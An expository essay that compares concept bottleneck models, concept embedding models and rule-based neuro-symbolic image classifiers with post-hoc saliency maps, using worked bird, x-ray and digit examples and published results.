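# Neuro-symbolic image classifiers compared with post-hoc saliency maps

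## Two ways to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as the species of a bird or the severity of arthritis in a knee x-ray. Most today are neural networks, which learn the rule linking picture to label from thousands of labelled examples rather than following one their designers wrote. The learned rule can be very accurate and still make no sense to the person who has to act on its output.

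Researchers explain image classifiers in two ways. Some leave the trained network unchanged and compute a heat map of the pixels that mattered to a given prediction. Others change the network so that it first scores named properties, such as "red crown" or "bone spur", and then derives the label from those scores.

### From pixels to a label

A male northern cardinal is a red bird with a pointed crest, a thick cone-shaped beak and a black patch around the beak. In the computer, a photograph of one is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results are the layer's features, which become the input to the next layer. Early features tend to respond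 to small patterns and later ones to larger things. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) gives the example of wheels and windows in one layer and a whole car in a later one. The last layer turns its features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

Training does not give features names. An algorithm compares the predicted label with the correct one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, using any set of features that achieves this. One feature may respond to both red plumage and red berries. Evidence of a crest may be spread across hundreds of features, none of which means "crest" on its own. People can try to name features afterwards by looking at the images that activate each one most strongly and deciding what those images have in common. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* lists this manual step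 as the main limitation of its method because it does not scale to large numbers of features.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) measured how well an ordinary network's features match named concepts, using bird photographs from the CUB dataset. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011) collected CUB's 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr. They had online workers mark each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of them the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. Some of the species, including many sparrows, are hard even for expert birdwatchers to tell apart. CUB has become the usual test for concept-based classifiers.

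Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to identify the species. For each of 112 attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape, they then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's features that predicts whether the attribute is present. The probes were wrong 9.3% of the time on average, compared with about 3% for networks that had learned the attributes directly. So even with the attribute names supplied from outside, the ordinary network's features predicted the attributes less accurately.

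### A heat map afterwards, or names on the way

A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate procedure for a trained model and plays no part in the prediction. For images, the usual form is the saliency map, a heat map that scores each pixel or region by its importance to a prediction. A map for the cardinal photograph might give high scores to the bird's head and low scores to the branches behind it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) counts saliency maps among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers, but *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on which question a map should answer. It separates questions of the form "why cardinal?" from questions of the form "why cardinal and not summer tanager?" (the tanager is another red songbird, without the crest).

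The other approach is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of 273 studies, treats this "interpretability by design" and post-hoc explanation as the two broad approaches to explainable AI. Interpretability by design is the older of the two. In the 1970s and 1980s, the medical expert system MYCIN could display the rules it had used to reach a diagnosis.

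Image classifiers that are explainable by design usually rely on concepts. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an image, and a concept score is the number a model gives for how strongly the concept is present. The most common design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts concept scores from the image and then predicts the label from those scores alone. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, notes that each concept in a CBM has its own unit, unlike in an ordinary network.

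Suppose a CBM gives the cardinal photograph 0.95 for "red crown", 0.9 for "crest", 0.9 for "cone-shaped beak" and 0.05 for "webbed feet". A formula with one weight for each pair of concept and species combines these numbers into a higher score for "cardinal" than for "summer tanager". The concept scores and weights are the explanation. A reader can see from them that the crest helped to separate the two red birds, whereas saliency maps for the two species might well highlight the same red head.

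Post-hoc explanations can also use named concepts instead of heat maps. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, describes concept activation vectors, which are directions in a trained network's features that correspond to a named concept. Researchers use them to test how sensitive a prediction is to a concept such as "crest" without changing the network.

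### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the model's output.

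Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would look silly and make them distrust the wrong predictions. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works, so an explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful.

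*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, says that a saliency map should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. We can't tell whether a map does this just by looking at it. A map can highlight the cardinal's crest, as a birdwatcher would expect, even if the crest had no effect on the output. If the map highlights the snow on the branch instead, the method may seem to have failed, but the map may be accurately showing that the classifier relies on snow to identify the bird.

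Snow would matter in this way if it were a confounder, a feature that occurs with the label in the training data but does not define it. If most of the cardinals in the training set sit in snow, a network can classify them correctly by detecting snow. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates the problem with artificial scenes. Every scene in one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but the large cube is always grey in the training data, so the network can learn to rely on the colour. Test accuracy does not reveal this mistake if the test images share the bias, which is a large part of why people want faithful explanations.

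Jacovi and Goldberg hold that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone has verified it, and that models built to be interpretable must pass the same tests as post-hoc methods. They cite attention mechanisms, network components that weight parts of the input. Some researchers had considered these readable by construction, until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that an explanation in terms of explicit symbols is faithful to the computation that runs over the symbols, but does not by itself explain how the neural network arrived at them. In the cardinal example, the weights explain the step from "crest" to "cardinal", but not how the network got from pixels to "crest".

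### What "neuro-symbolic" covers

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with the older AI tradition of manipulating explicit symbols and rules, though authors disagree about how broadly the term applies. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on systems in which a neural network extracts concepts and a logical formula, fixed in advance, restricts which labels may follow from them. In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The designers write this rule, so the network only has to learn to recognise pedestrians and red lights.

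Stammer and colleagues use "neuro-symbolic" more loosely, for any model with one module that turns the image into symbols people can understand and another that predicts the label from those symbols. They say the second module could use logical rules, but theirs is a Set Transformer, a neural network that they need a post-hoc method to explain. Marra and colleagues note that the symbols in many neuro-symbolic systems act as a bottleneck, much as concepts do in a concept bottleneck model (CBM), and they include CBMs among the methods for giving symbols their intended meaning.

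From here on, "neuro-symbolic classifier" means a classifier in which a neural network recognises concepts and an explicit formula or set of rules determines the class from them. This includes linear formulas over concept scores as well as logical rules, but excludes classifiers that use a second neural network, such as the Set Transformer, for the second step.

### From attribute classifiers to concept bottlenecks

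Classifiers of this kind predate the dominance of deep networks. In 2009 three groups published systems built on "attributes", their word for concepts. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) aimed to recognise animals without any training pictures of them. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and matched them to an existing table of how strongly people associate each of 85 attributes with each kind. A system that has learned to detect stripes and hooves on other animals can then use a description of a zebra to recognise one.

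In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for traits such as age, hair colour and glasses, and a final classifier that compared the two photographs' lists of scores. On the standard benchmark, this cut the error rate by about 24% relative to the best earlier method. Labelling was a bottleneck, as the team had to collect over 125,000 labels from online workers, which took a month and cost a little under $5,000.

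The third group ran into two problems that researchers still work on. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, proposed to move object recognition "from naming to describing", with a list of 64 attributes. The first problem was that the list was too short. Even when given the correct attributes, a simple classifier told the object classes apart with only 74% accuracy, because a cat and a dog can share every attribute on the list. The second problem was that some attributes tend to appear together. In pictures of cars, buses and trains, wheels are surrounded by metal, so a "wheel" detector may learn "metallic" instead and then fail on a wooden carriage. The correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71 in the group's main dataset and 0.17 in a second dataset they collected with different objects.

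Neural networks that go straight from pixels to label soon became more accurate than these systems. According to Koh and colleagues, this left the impression that there was a trade-off between using concepts and achieving high accuracy. Researchers kept using attributes mainly for tasks with very few training examples. In 2020, Koh and colleagues revived the idea for ordinary classification by giving a modern deep network a layer of named concepts. Of the CBM papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025.

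### The case in six premises

The argument for preferring a concept-based classifier to an ordinary network with a saliency map needs six premises. Different authors lean on different ones.

1. The model computes the label from the concept scores alone. No side route runs from the pixels to "cardinal". A network that predicts concepts merely as an extra task, next to the label, does not qualify, since changing its score for "crest" would leave the label as it was.

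2. The concept scores mean what their names say. A high score for "crest" reflects a crest in the picture and not the snow behind it. Koh and colleagues estimate how far this holds by comparing predicted concepts with human annotations on images that they kept out of training.

3. A person can follow the step from concepts to label. For this reason designers often keep the step to a linear formula or one with few terms, as Knab and colleagues report, and leave the complicated computation to the part of the model that recognises concepts.

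4. The cost in accuracy is tolerable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing them.

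5. A saliency map comes from a separate computation, which may not match the model's own. Rudin argues this for post-hoc explanations in general. An explanation that agreed with the model completely would be equal to the model, and nobody would then need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where.

6. A saliency map shows where in the image the evidence lies and not which property of that place counted. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Stammer and colleagues compare such maps to a child who points at something but cannot say why it matters. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour gave away the answer; it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 23% on test images with the colours reassigned. When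 it labelled a zero as a nine, the map lit up the zero, which is the right object, with no sign that the colour had caused the error.

A concept-based explanation is reliable only if all the premises about concepts hold. A classifier could derive "cardinal" strictly from its score for "crest", by a checkable formula, and its explanation would still mislead if that score tracked snow. The two complaints about saliency maps, however, are independent. Even if a better algorithm made the map agree fully with the model, someone looking at the map for the zero would still not learn that the colour caused the error.

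## Concept bottlenecks: named concepts first, then the label

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) applies two functions in sequence. The concept predictor g takes an image x and returns k concept scores, and the label predictor f takes those scores and returns the label. The prediction is therefore f(g(x)), which depends on the image only through the k scores. Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts for the bird photographs in CUB.

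The design assumes that once the true concepts c are known, the image x holds no further information about the label y, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. This assumption fails if, for example, two sparrow species share every listed attribute and differ only in a faint stripe above the eye that is not on the list. A CBM trained on these birds will either confuse them or encode information about the stripe in the scores of other concepts, a problem known as leakage.

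The architecture of a CBM guarantees the first premise of the case for concept-based classifiers, that the model computes the label from the concept scores alone. The separate assumption that the listed concepts are enough to determine the label may or may not hold, depending on the list.

### A worked example

Suppose a CBM gives a photograph 0.9 for "black wing", 0.7 for "red crown" and 0.8 for "thick beak", and its label predictor has weights of 2, −4 and 1 on these concepts for the class "crow". The total is

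2 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.8 = −0.2

If the model accepts a class only when its total is above zero, it rejects "crow". The three terms are +1.8, −2.8 and +0.8, so the negative "red crown" term caused the rejection. A birdwatcher looks at the photograph, sees that the red patch is a berry behind the bird's head, and sets "red crown" to 0. The total becomes 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and the model accepts "crow". In an intervention like this, a person replaces a predicted concept score with a corrected value, and the model recomputes the label. The rejection was close, since any "red crown" score below 0.65 would have given "crow" without the correction.

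A model for all 200 species in CUB needs 22,400 such weights and chooses the species with the highest total.

Most CBMs use a linear formula like this one. Of the 108 works in the table in Knab and colleagues' 2026 survey, 71 have a linear label predictor, 16 use a small neural network, which is harder to read, and only six use symbolic rules. If the concept scores are themselves weighted sums of a network's features, the linear formula's output is just another weighted sum of those features, and the concepts may constrain it very little. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a linearity problem that lets recent CBMs bypass the bottleneck, and inserts a non-linear layer between concepts and classifier to fix it.

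### Three ways to train the two halves

Training a CBM requires images that people have annotated with both the concepts and the label. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding a loss, a penalty that grows with the difference between each unit and its concept. Let L be the loss on the label and C the loss on the concepts, summed over all k concepts. The training regimes differ in what f receives as input and in whether g is also trained to reduce L. Each regime sums its losses over the training images.

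- **Independent:** choose g to minimise Σ C(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise Σ L(f(c), y).
- **Sequential:** choose g in the same way, then freeze it and choose f to minimise Σ L(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint:** choose f and g together to minimise Σ [L(f(g(x)), y) + λ C(g(x), c)].

Under independent training, f learns from the true concepts but receives predicted ones when the model is in use. Sequential training removes this mismatch because f learns from the predicted scores and can adapt to their typical errors. In joint training, the label also influences the concept scores.

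In joint training, the weight λ sets how much matching the concept annotations counts relative to predicting the label. A large λ heavily penalizes concept scores that differ from the annotations, so the result approaches sequential training. With a small λ, the score for "red crown" can come to reflect features other than red crowns if that helps to identify species. At λ = 0, training no longer pushes the units to match their named concepts, and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. Knab and colleagues list joint training among the most common strategies and warn that it can cause leakage.

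### The founding study: knees and birds

Koh and colleagues compared the three regimes with a standard network on two tasks. The first was to grade knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients with or at risk of knee osteoarthritis. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The label was the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the usual measure of severity, which the team condensed to a scale from 0 to 3. They used ten concepts that radiologists consult when assigning this grade: narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and bone spurs and hardened bone at four positions each. They dropped eight others, such as cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the x-rays.

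The second task was to identify the 200 species in CUB. The original attribute labels were unreliable because they came from online workers who were not bird experts and might disagree on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The team therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow counted as having black wings. The team then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

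The bird model used a linear label predictor. The x-ray model used a small three-layer network, so a radiologist could not read its step from concepts to grade as a formula.

| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
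| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, averages that give large errors extra weight. An error of 1 in the grade is one step on the scale from 0 to 3. The standard network's concept errors come from linear probes.

On the x-rays, all three CBMs did slightly better than the standard network. On the birds, they did worse, though joint training closed most of the gap. The sequential x-ray model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the training set is very large. There, the excess error of an independent CBM, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

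((k/d) × a + b) / (a + b)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input values, a the variance of the noise in the label and b the variance of the noise in the concepts. With a tenth as many concepts as inputs, and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, the ratio is at most 0.18. So a few cleanly annotated concepts can make a noisy label much easier to learn. Real x-ray networks are not linear, so the formula only indicates when a CBM might be expected to help.

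The team got its lowest error on the birds, 16.2%, with a network that predicted the concepts only as an extra task alongside the label, a design the first premise excludes.

### Correcting concepts, and changing the background

To simulate an expert working with the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the annotated values and recomputed the label. On the x-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others with no corrections and the best with all ten, as expected, since its label predictor had learned from true concepts.

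For the bird images, the researchers corrected related attributes together, because someone who reports the wing colour settles "red wing", "black wing" and the rest at once. They chose the groups at random, and accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The sequential and joint bird models pass on raw scores that can take any value, rather than probabilities between 0 and 1, so no number obviously means "present". The researchers used a value near the top of each score's range in the training data for "present" and one near the bottom for "absent". Interventions worked better when they trained a joint model to pass on probabilities, but the error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

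These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. In the bird experiment, the "correct" concept values came from the majority vote for the species, so each correction gave the model information about the right answer as well as the photograph. The x-ray data have a similar flaw, because some of the concept values came from the grade. Radiologists had recorded most of the concepts only for patients who reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit, and the team set these concepts to zero for everyone else. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

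Their last experiment tested what happens when a confounder changes. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species one type of background during training. At test time they shuffled the pairings, so a robin always seen against the sky in training might appear on a grassy plain. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the joint and independent CBMs each misclassified 48.2%. They attribute the CBMs' lower error to the fact that many species share each concept. Black wings, for example, occur against many different backgrounds in the training data, so the background is a poor guide to them. The CBMs' concept error was still about 7%, roughly double the figure for ordinary photographs. They add that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

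### What an intervention proves

An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the bird or knee itself. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling may accompany severe knee arthritis without causing it, but a CBM can still use a swelling score to predict the arthritis grade. Correcting that score may improve the prediction, but this doesn't show that reducing the swelling would cure the arthritis.

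The intervention does establish that the label depends on the score. If setting "red crown" to 0 turns a rejection of "crow" into an acceptance, then the score affected the output, and an explanation that cites it is accurate on that point. A saliency map offers no comparable control, since editing the map leaves the prediction unchanged. The linear probes on the standard network have the same limitation. Koh and colleagues note that even if a probe finds a combination of features that tracks narrowed joints, it is unclear how to change the network's features to alter that concept alone.

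Intervening on one image cannot show that a concept score represents the concept it is named after, since a misnamed score would change the label just as readily. Interventions on many images are more informative, because substituting true values should reduce the error only if the label predictor uses the score roughly as its name implies. In a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, where the concept scores had drifted from the annotations, Koh and colleagues found that substituting the true values slightly increased the error.

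However, a weak response to corrections can come from the label predictor as well as from badly named concepts. When the team replaced the small network in the x-ray label predictor with a linear formula, interventions became less effective for reasons they could not explain, even though the concept predictions were just as accurate.

### Which concepts to correct first

With 112 concepts, a concept error of 3% means three or four mistakes per photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a single wrong concept increased the species error on CUB by 25%, and that the error continued to rise rapidly with each further mistake. An expert's time is expensive, so it matters which mistakes they look for first.

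They compared random choice with several rules for ranking the concepts. The simplest rule starts with the concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. In the crow example, it picks "red crown" at 0.7 ahead of the concepts at 0.8 and 0.9. A more complex rule estimates how much the label prediction would change if an expert checked the concept. It computes the prediction with the concept's score set to 0 and again with it set to 1, measures how much each result differs from the current prediction, and averages the two differences, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to that value.

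On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when the most uncertain scores came first. The gap was smaller when the experts corrected whole groups of related attributes, with 11 of the 28 groups needed in random order and 7 by uncertainty. On SkinCon, a set of 3,230 images of skin disease that specialists had annotated with concepts, the rule based on expected change worked best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller than on the birds. As a benchmark, Shin and colleagues also ranked concepts by their actual error. This ranking did exceptionally well on every dataset, but it can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct concept values in advance. Unlike the uncertainty rule, it prioritizes confident mistakes. If the model scored a berry as a red crown with 0.99 confidence, the uncertainty rule would put that score among the last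 for the expert to check.

With every concept corrected, the error fell to zero on CUB but stayed at around 29% on SkinCon. The CUB result is largely due to the majority vote, which gives every photograph of a species the same list of attributes, so correcting all of them amounts to looking up the species. On SkinCon, corrections increased the error of the sequential and joint models. The authors suspect that the dataset has too few concepts and that leakage plays a part. They reproduced the effect of missing concepts with artificial data. When they hid half of the concepts that determined the label, correcting all the visible ones still left an error of about 13%, compared with zero when none were hidden.

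Shin and colleagues found two further problems in how researchers run these experiments. One is how they label body parts that are out of view. Researchers commonly set the concepts for a hidden wing to zero, as Koh's team did on CUB. But a zero for "black wing" means that the wing is not black, even though nobody can see it. To isolate the effect, Shin and colleagues used only photographs for which the model already had every concept right. Interventions should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

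The other problem is the majority vote itself. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. A model trained on the majority labels identifies a white-bellied black tern correctly if it scores the underparts as black, but may name the wrong species if it scores them as white, as the photograph shows. Correcting the concept to match the photograph can therefore cause a misclassification, and setting it to the wrong value can fix one. Shin and colleagues point out that this would be more serious with people. If most of the physicians in a dataset were white and race were one of the concepts, the model might identify an Asian physician's occupation correctly only if it got their race wrong.

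### Vectors in place of scores

When the concept list is incomplete, a CBM has to lose accuracy or leak. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy with a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector, a list of numbers that can hold more information than a single score.

1. A neural network turns the image into a set of features.
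2. For each concept, two small layers turn these features into two vectors, one to represent the concept as present and the other to represent it as absent. On CUB each vector has 16 numbers.
3. A scoring function reads both vectors and returns the probability p that the concept is present. This is the concept score that the user sees.
4. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to that probability: p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).
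5. It joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end and passes them to a linear label predictor.

The model learns concepts and labels jointly, with a weight on the concept loss that plays the role of λ. An expert intervenes by setting a concept's probability p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the concept's two vectors. If the model gives "red crown" a probability of 0.1 but the bird has one, setting p to 1 replaces a mixture that is 90% the "absent" vector with the "present" vector alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also set p to its true value at random during training, a quarter of the time, so that the label predictor learns to respond to these corrections.

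On CUB, the CEM identified 77.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.0% for a joint CBM with ordinary scores and 73.4% for a network without concepts. (With a different underlying network, Koh's joint CBM had reached 80.1% and the standard network 82.5%.) The CEM also did best on a harder test with photographs of celebrities, where the label encoded eight yes-or-no attributes but the models received annotations for only six. It scored 30.6%, against 25.1% for the CBM and 26.8% for the network without concepts. The CEM predicted the concepts about as accurately as the CBM did, so its more accurate labels did not come from recognising the concepts better.

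The gain most likely comes from the vectors that a CEM passes to its label predictor, and these vectors also weaken the first premise. The user sees 112 probabilities, but the label predictor receives 112 vectors of 16 numbers each, or 1,792 numbers in all, which the network computes separately for each image. Two birds can both have a probability of 1 for "white wings" and still have different vectors for it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "white wings" form two clusters, present and absent, and that birds of the same species lie close together within each cluster. They take this as a sign that the model has learned a richer version of the concept. But vectors that group birds by species hold information about the label beyond whether a bird has white wings.

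One of their artificial tests uses only two concepts. The label is "yes" when exactly one concept is present and "no" otherwise, a rule that no linear formula over two concept scores can compute. The CBM and the CEM both had linear label predictors, but the CBM was right 51% of the time, which is about chance, and the CEM was right 99% of the time. If each concept in the CEM had one fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", a linear predictor could not have computed the rule either. So the vectors must have varied with the input in ways that the two concept probabilities do not show, and the network must have computed part of the rule before the bottleneck.

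Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all the information in a CEM still flows through concepts, because the training signal for each concept acts on its whole vector. As evidence, they measure how well images group by concept when sorted by their vectors. On CUB, the CEM scored 86 out of 100 and the ordinary CBM scored 81. This shows that the vectors contain the named concept, but they could also contain other information.

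The researchers' own intervention experiments suggest that a CEM's concept vectors carry information beyond the named concepts. When they set a few concepts to the wrong value, the ordinary CBMs quickly lost accuracy and the CEM lost little. They present this as robustness to mistakes by human experts, and suggest that even the "incorrect" vectors carry information useful for the task. This is a drawback for someone who wants to know why the model labelled a bird "crow", because a CEM can predict the right species even with "red crown" set to the wrong value. The list of concept probabilities is therefore not a complete account of what determined the label.

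## Logical rules in place of a linear formula

A linear label predictor adds up one term per concept, and the size of each term does not depend on the other concepts. This makes the predictor easy to read, but it cannot express some simple rules. One is "exactly one of A and B", also called exclusive or (XOR), which is the rule in the CEM's two-concept test. Suppose A and B are concepts with scores of 0 or 1, and a formula multiplies them by weights a and b, adds a constant c, and outputs "yes" when the total is above zero.

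| A | B | Correct answer | What the formula needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | c ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | a + c > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | b + c > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | a + b + c ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" rows gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the two "no" rows gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0, so no weights satisfy both. The one-line logical rule "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" fits all four rows.

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is white or brown depending on its surroundings. A linear formula with positive weights on both colours would accept a white fox or a brown one. It would go wrong only on an animal with both colours, which would get the highest total. So the limitation matters only if that combination occurs in the images and needs a different label.

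A small neural network that predicts the label could compute XOR, but it would violate the third premise, that a person can follow the step from concepts to label. Logical rules can express combinations like XOR and may still be readable, depending on where the rules come from and how many there are.

### Rules that people write in advance

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2018, combines neural networks with rules that a person has written. Its usual test is to add the digits in two pictures from MNIST, a collection of small pictures of single handwritten digits. The training data contain the sum for each pair but not the value of each digit.

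1. A neural network turns each picture into ten probabilities, one for each digit.
2. A rule written by the designers defines the sum as Z if the first picture shows X, the second shows Y, and X + Y = Z.
3. For each possible Z, the system finds every pair of digits that satisfies the rule, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair, and adds up the products.

Suppose the network gives the first picture 0.7 for "3" and 0.3 for "5", and the second picture 0.6 for "5" and 0.4 for "3". Two pairs of digits add up to 8, so

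P(8) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The other possible sums are 6, with a probability of 0.28, and 10, with 0.18.

If the correct sum is 8, training adjusts the network to raise P(8). Moving a little probability to "3" for the first picture raises P(8) by 0.6 times that amount, compared with 0.4 times for "5", so training favours "3". Over many pairs, the network learns to recognise digits without digit labels, although in some tasks a network can learn the wrong concepts and still produce correct final labels.

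*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna et al., 2023) reports that DeepProbLog gets 97.2% of the sums right. Three other systems that were given the rule for addition scored between 97.7% and 98.0%. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini et al., 2024) reports that an ordinary network trained on the same task averaged 83.3%, with large differences between runs. The experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but a network that has to learn addition from examples clearly has a harder task.

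DeepProbLog easily meets the third premise here, because one familiar rule covers all 100 pairs of digits. But somebody has to know the rule already, because, as Vemuri and colleagues point out, systems like DeepProbLog can learn how probable a rule is but not the rule itself. For the bird photographs in CUB, the designers would have to write definitions of 200 species that also hold for unusual birds, such as the black terns with white bellies.

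### Rules extracted from a trained network

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) replaces the last layers of an ordinary trained convolutional network with rules. The network slides small filters across the image, and each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers that shows how strongly it responds at each position.

1. For every training image, the method condenses each filter's grid into one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values.
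2. It converts this number to 1 if it exceeds the filter's threshold, and to 0 otherwise. The threshold is 0.6 times the filter's average over the training images plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. A filter with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 therefore counts as active above 9.5.
3. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M takes the resulting table of zeros and ones, with one row per image, and searches for conditions that hold for many images of one class and few images of the others.
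4. If a rule still covers images from other classes, the learner swaps the two groups and searches for conditions that pick out the wrongly covered images. These conditions become exceptions to the rule.
5. For a new image, an interpreter goes through the rules in order, and the first rule whose conditions hold gives the class.

The results are default rules, which apply unless there is an exception. The standard example is "X flies if X is a bird and X is not a penguin". A NeSyFOLD rule might be "the image is a bathroom if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is not active, and exception 1 does not apply". Another rule would define exception 1. Two settings control how detailed the rules become. One limits each rule's ratio of false positives to true positives, and the other sets the minimum number of training images per rule.

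Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, adapt the method to vision transformers, a newer type of network. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and mixes information from all of them, so it has no filters that each respond to a local pattern. Padalkar and Gupta replace its final layer with 128 units whose values lie between 0 and 1, and train the network with three penalties. The first makes the values similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. The second pushes each value towards 0 or 1, so that rounding loses little information. The third keeps most values near 0. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the rounded values.

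Both teams used photographs of rooms and roads from the Places dataset and pictures of German traffic signs. The NeSyFOLD figures below are for a version that first retrains the network so that each class depends on a few strongly active filters. "Conditions" is the total number in the rule set.

| Images | Plain convolutional network | NeSyFOLD | Conditions | Plain transformer | Transformer with rules | Conditions |
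|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 92% | 12 | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 86% | 16 | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 91% | 7 | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 78% | 23 | 91% | 98% | 5 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 67% | 30 | 90% | 98% | 5 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 44% | 65 | 76% | 94% | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 99 | 99% | 98% | 51 |

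NeSyFOLD is less accurate than the plain network on every dataset, by 12.3 percentage points on average. (Padalkar and Gupta put the average loss at 10.1 points, but their figure matches how often the rules agreed with the original network, not how often they were right.) The loss grows from 5 points with two types of room to 26 with ten. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to converting filter responses to zeros and ones, which discards more information when the filters have to represent more classes. Without the retraining step, the rule sets were more than three times as long on average and slightly less accurate.

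On the ten rooms, the rules and the original network gave the same label for only 49% of the images, so the rules explain the original network poorly. But if the rules replace the network's last layers, as in NeSyFOLD, they compute the label themselves. The rules then explain the new classifier's labels faithfully, although the disagreement with the original network lowers accuracy.

The transformer with rules is 5.1 points more accurate than the plain transformer on average, but the rules may not be the reason. Padalkar and Gupta trained the plain transformer with an ordinary classification loss and used their three penalties to train the one with rules. Isolating the effect of the rules would require comparing them with a linear formula over the same 128 units.

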